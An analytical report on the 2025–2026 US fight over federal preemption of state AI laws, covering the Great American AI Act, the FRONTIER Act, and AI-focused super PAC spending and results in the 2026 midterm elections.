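The next attempt began in November 2025, when Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but the text released on December 7 left it out. Safety groups, parents and state officials had campaigned against it, using much the same arguments as in the summer and new polls.

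This defeat is weaker evidence of what persuades Republicans. The defense bill could not use reconciliation, so 41 senators could block it. Democrats had 47, enough to do so without Blackburn, Hawley or any other Republican. There was also no roll call on preemption, so it's impossible to tell how many Republicans would have supported it after Trump's appeal.

Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which led to the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. The order also cut off some of the remaining BEAD money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That provision revived Cruz's idea of using broadband grants as leverage, but without a vote in Congress.

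The privacy group EPIC has repeatedly pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration has since tried other routes. On July 1, 2026, exactly a year after the 99 to 1 vote, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state laws.

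Lawsuits may push states to weaken AI laws even without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, which regulates AI systems that make important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The act had been controversial in Colorado since it passed in 2024, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

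By June 2026, two House members had written a bipartisan compromise on preemption. That month, Andy Jung of the free-market group TechFreedom, who wants a national framework, concluded that preemption would need such a compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they did not introduce as a bill. On July 23, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a shorter bill drawn from the draft's rules for frontier developers.

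Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would still let them regulate how people used one. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override, and said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

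Opponents organized within days. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state. More than 130 organizations and individuals signed a letter to congressional leaders, which Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces. Over 200 state legislators from 42 states signed another, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The table lists their arguments alongside two appeals from 2025, from the governors and from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

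| Letter | Main argument | Harms it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors, 2025 | States must keep the power to protect their citizens | None in particular |
| Megan Garcia, 2025 | Companies would face "no rules and no accountability" | Chatbots that groom children and encourage suicide |
| Organizations, 2026 | The ban would reach almost any AI law, and lawsuits would scare states out of enforcing the rest | Sexual and suicidal chatbot conversations, deepfakes, biased decisions, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
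| State legislators, 2026 | The draft would cancel state laws without replacing them | Use of copyrighted work, child abuse images, discrimination, loss of privacy |

All four defend the states, and three mention harm to children. Only the organizations bring up catastrophic risks, in one sentence of a list and one example. They don't mention loss of control, although the draft covered it. This emphasis reflects their signatories, who include unions, songwriters, environmental groups and parents who have lost children. The Alliance for Secure AI is one of the few signatories that work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

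The safety groups' own statements were similar. The draft bill addressed their main worry, but they opposed it mostly with their partners' arguments. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because states had done "far more" on child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

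The organizations' best argument was about the line between developing a model and using it. If a state bars AI systems from explaining how to build a bioweapon, the company has to train its model to refuse, and training is development. The company could therefore claim that a rule about the model's behavior was a rule about its development. Even if the company might lose in court, a state attorney general with a small budget could decide not to bring the case. The draft's exception for laws on use would not have settled this, because judges would have had to decide whether each law regulated development or use.

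### What the sponsors changed

The FRONTIER Act addressed much of this criticism. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes a preemption clause that covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws to AI companies, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Parents' groups, unions, and musicians would therefore keep most of what they were defending.

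The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the preemption clause targets. The sponsors had narrowed the clause until it covered almost nothing except frontier safety. This made it easier for the other partners to accept, but safety advocates had to decide whether the federal rules were worth losing those state laws.

Those rules go well beyond the three state laws. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then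 suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation.

The organizations had complained that the June draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". The July bill comes much closer to requiring this. But its standard weighs benefits against catastrophe, which leaves plenty of room for argument, and a commerce secretary who dislikes regulation might never use the emergency power.

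The sponsors changed their position again after the election. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stay in force. That is close to what unions, consumer groups and safety groups have asked for since the spring. The House had not passed the bill by the end of November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the committees.

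These revisions are better evidence of influence than the defense bill, because the text changed twice in the direction opponents wanted. But the letters, advertisements, district polls, House Democrats' rejection of the draft and the election all pushed in that direction, so the revisions can't show which of them mattered. Trahan may have responded to an argument about children, to fear of her own voters, or to the fact that a Democratic House would have no need to accept less.

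A federal floor would also not resolve the industry's original complaint, because companies could still face different, stricter rules in every state that chose to write them. Someone would also have to decide which of those rules count as "more protective". Obernolte and his Republican cosponsors presented the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Trahan's version replaces theirs, they will have much less reason to vote for it.

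## What the 2026 elections showed

Lori Trahan called for a federal floor after Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Four weeks after the vote, she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails on AI and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

There is little evidence that many people chose a candidate because of AI, and it is hard to show that money from the AI industry changed many results. There is better evidence that legislators now think voters care about AI, and that belief could affect bills even if it is partly mistaken.

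### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the industry's network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Gage lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

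Public First, the network led by Brad Carson, formed a few months later to oppose it. By November, Anthropic had given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, twice its first gift. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

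Both networks have a separate super PAC for each party. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they linked to the AI industry. Gage calls these two groups populist and gives the following results for November.

| Group | Super PACs | Record in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
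| Public First | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Same name | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Same name | All six candidates it opposed lost |

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million for or against candidates. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

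### Why a high win rate means little

The AI networks copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The method is to raise an intimidating amount of money, then reward friendly politicians in both parties and punish opponents.

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Winning those 74 races and half of the other 18 would still produce a 90 percent win rate. Fairshake spent about half of its money backing candidates who lost.

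Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money, about $10 million, on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on a sure winner may earn the group gratitude, but the win isn't evidence that voters liked the group's position or that its ads worked.

The populist groups took on harder races, but their perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their eleven victories count his defeat twice. Nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

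### What the advertisements said

The networks mostly avoided AI in their early advertisements and focused on immigration, Trump and health care. This made sense for Leading the Future, since its cause was unpopular. In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Public First had a more popular cause, but few voters were choosing a candidate because of it. With a separate super PAC for each party, a network could also appeal to Trump's supporters in one district and his opponents in another.

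By autumn, many more campaign advertisements mentioned AI, though most known examples came from candidates and parties rather than the two networks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime.

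The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half the key battleground races. The committee posts these messages publicly because it can't coordinate privately with super PACs. It often attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for data center developers. In South Carolina's Senate race, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", according to Forward Blue's *The Blue Wave and What Comes Next* (2026).

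Republicans used the subject too. A pro-Trump super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Extinction was a much rarer theme. Hashim and colleagues mention one Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause it. A campaign paid for this warning even though extinction had done poorly in message tests, but it's unclear from one advertisement whether the warning won votes. Most campaigns seem to have agreed with the message testers and talked about harms that voters could see.

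### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary on June 23 in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. Nine candidates ran for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, campaigned on his knowledge of technology and made populist attacks on AI money.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups on the safety side spent $19 million for him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). About $15 million of the support came from Public First. By Sledge's narrower count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million on this race, more than two fifths of their total spending in primaries.

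Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher disowned both sides' money in his victory speech and promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

The industry could not claim much of a policy victory, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. Voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man, so the result can't show whether Bores's message about AI helped or hurt him. He could easily have lost for other reasons, since Lasher was the favorite and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to support him.

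Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, thinks the industry's attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). The attacks certainly made Bores better known. But his supporters spent $19 million, more than twice as much as his opponents, which could also explain his rise, and Calvin's group had its own reasons to credit the backlash instead.

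Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry, while Public First wanted to show that it would support those who did. Neither signal was very clear after this race. An ambitious legislator could see that sponsoring an AI safety law might attract $8 million in spending against them, but also that another supporter of the same law had won.

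Sponsoring a frontier safety law evidently doesn't end a Democrat's career, at least in a liberal city. Scott Wiener won his San Francisco race in November with Public First's support. Many of Leading the Future's backers despised him for SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. One of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti, suggested that Wiener would end up in Big Tech's pocket.

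### Doug Fiefia in Utah

On the same day as the New York primary, Doug Fiefia won the Republican primary for a Utah Senate seat. He had spent months defying the White House over his transparency bill, and he campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". His victory shows that a Republican could resist the Trump administration on AI and still win a primary in a conservative state.

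Fiefia may have won his state senate primary mainly for reasons other than AI. He was already a state representative, and few voters follow such primaries closely, so his reputation, his opponent or a local issue may have mattered more. There is no poll of his voters that might separate these explanations. Axios reports no figures for AI spending against him, so his race is also a poor test of whether a candidate can survive an expensive attack.

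Another Utah primary that day turned out differently. State legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore and tried to make his position on Stratos, a huge proposed data center, a central issue. Moore won without opposing the project. He argued that data centers were important to national security and that local communities should have a say about water. Attacking an opponent over AI therefore did not guarantee success, even where many people disliked a particular project, though Moore had the usual advantages of an incumbent.

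### Did voters choose on AI?

Polls seem to conflict on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said the two were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in response to an open-ended question in an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22 percent named the economy.

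Most of the difference comes from the wording, because the exit poll named AI and let voters count several factors as major. By June, Blue Rose Research had found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue it measured, but AI still ranked 29th out of 39.

The Democratic victory has stronger explanations than AI. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda and says the war with Iran and rising costs made them worse for Republicans. The day after the election, Hashim wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

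The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. This could be consistent with the polls if AI influenced voters through other issues, and Hashim and colleagues argue that it added to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. That is plausible but hard to test, because almost any vote about the economy could then count as partly a vote about AI.

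The ballot measures are much better evidence because people voted on data centers directly. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes confirm that opposition to data centers reaches well beyond one party, but they don't show whether voters think companies should test their models for catastrophic risks.

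### Did AI money change results?

Public First's record suggests that a candidate's party mattered far more than AI money. The network had the same aims in every race, but its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so in that race the strong year for Democrats helped the AI industry's candidate.

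Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general-election race supported Graham in South Carolina. Press reports put the spending at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost, as did the Republicans the network backed in Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st. Hashim counts only the South Carolina race as competitive, but the network won no competitive race by either count. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that night, so Graham might have lost regardless of campaign spending or what anyone said about data centers.

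The money could have made a difference in a close primary, where voters can't choose by party. But in the biggest primary fight, the two networks offset each other's spending, and a third candidate won. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First set out to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans the safety side backed lost, so it has few new Republican allies in Congress. This is a practical problem because Senate Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a safety law.

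### What legislators now believe

Advertisements about AI spread into battleground races before the election. Campaigns don't pay for advertisements on subjects they think voters ignore, so their use there shows that many strategists expected the issue to help. Representative Greg Casar also promised to bring AI executives before Congress if Democrats won the House. After the election, some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, according to Hashim. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

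Some Republicans also want a position on the issue. Nathaniel Moran, cosponsor of the House kill-switch bill, wrote a companion piece to Trahan's essay titled "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely". Where Trahan appealed to voters' demand for rules, Moran's title combined safety with competition against other countries, much as advocates had done when lobbying the Trump administration.

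Legislators may also be less afraid of the industry. White argues that super PACs like Fairshake get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this fear is harder to sustain after expensive defeats. Hashim expects the same for AI groups. He predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Yet Leading the Future still has money and says it is planning for 2028, and a member in a close race may remember the $8 million spent against Bores.

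Legislators could turn away from frontier safety toward policies they think voters want. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that Democrats must pass AI policies that people notice in their daily lives, and that this pressure may divide a party whose winning candidates had little in common. Voters would notice a lower electricity bill or a safer chatbot for their children, but most would never know if a testing law had prevented a catastrophe.
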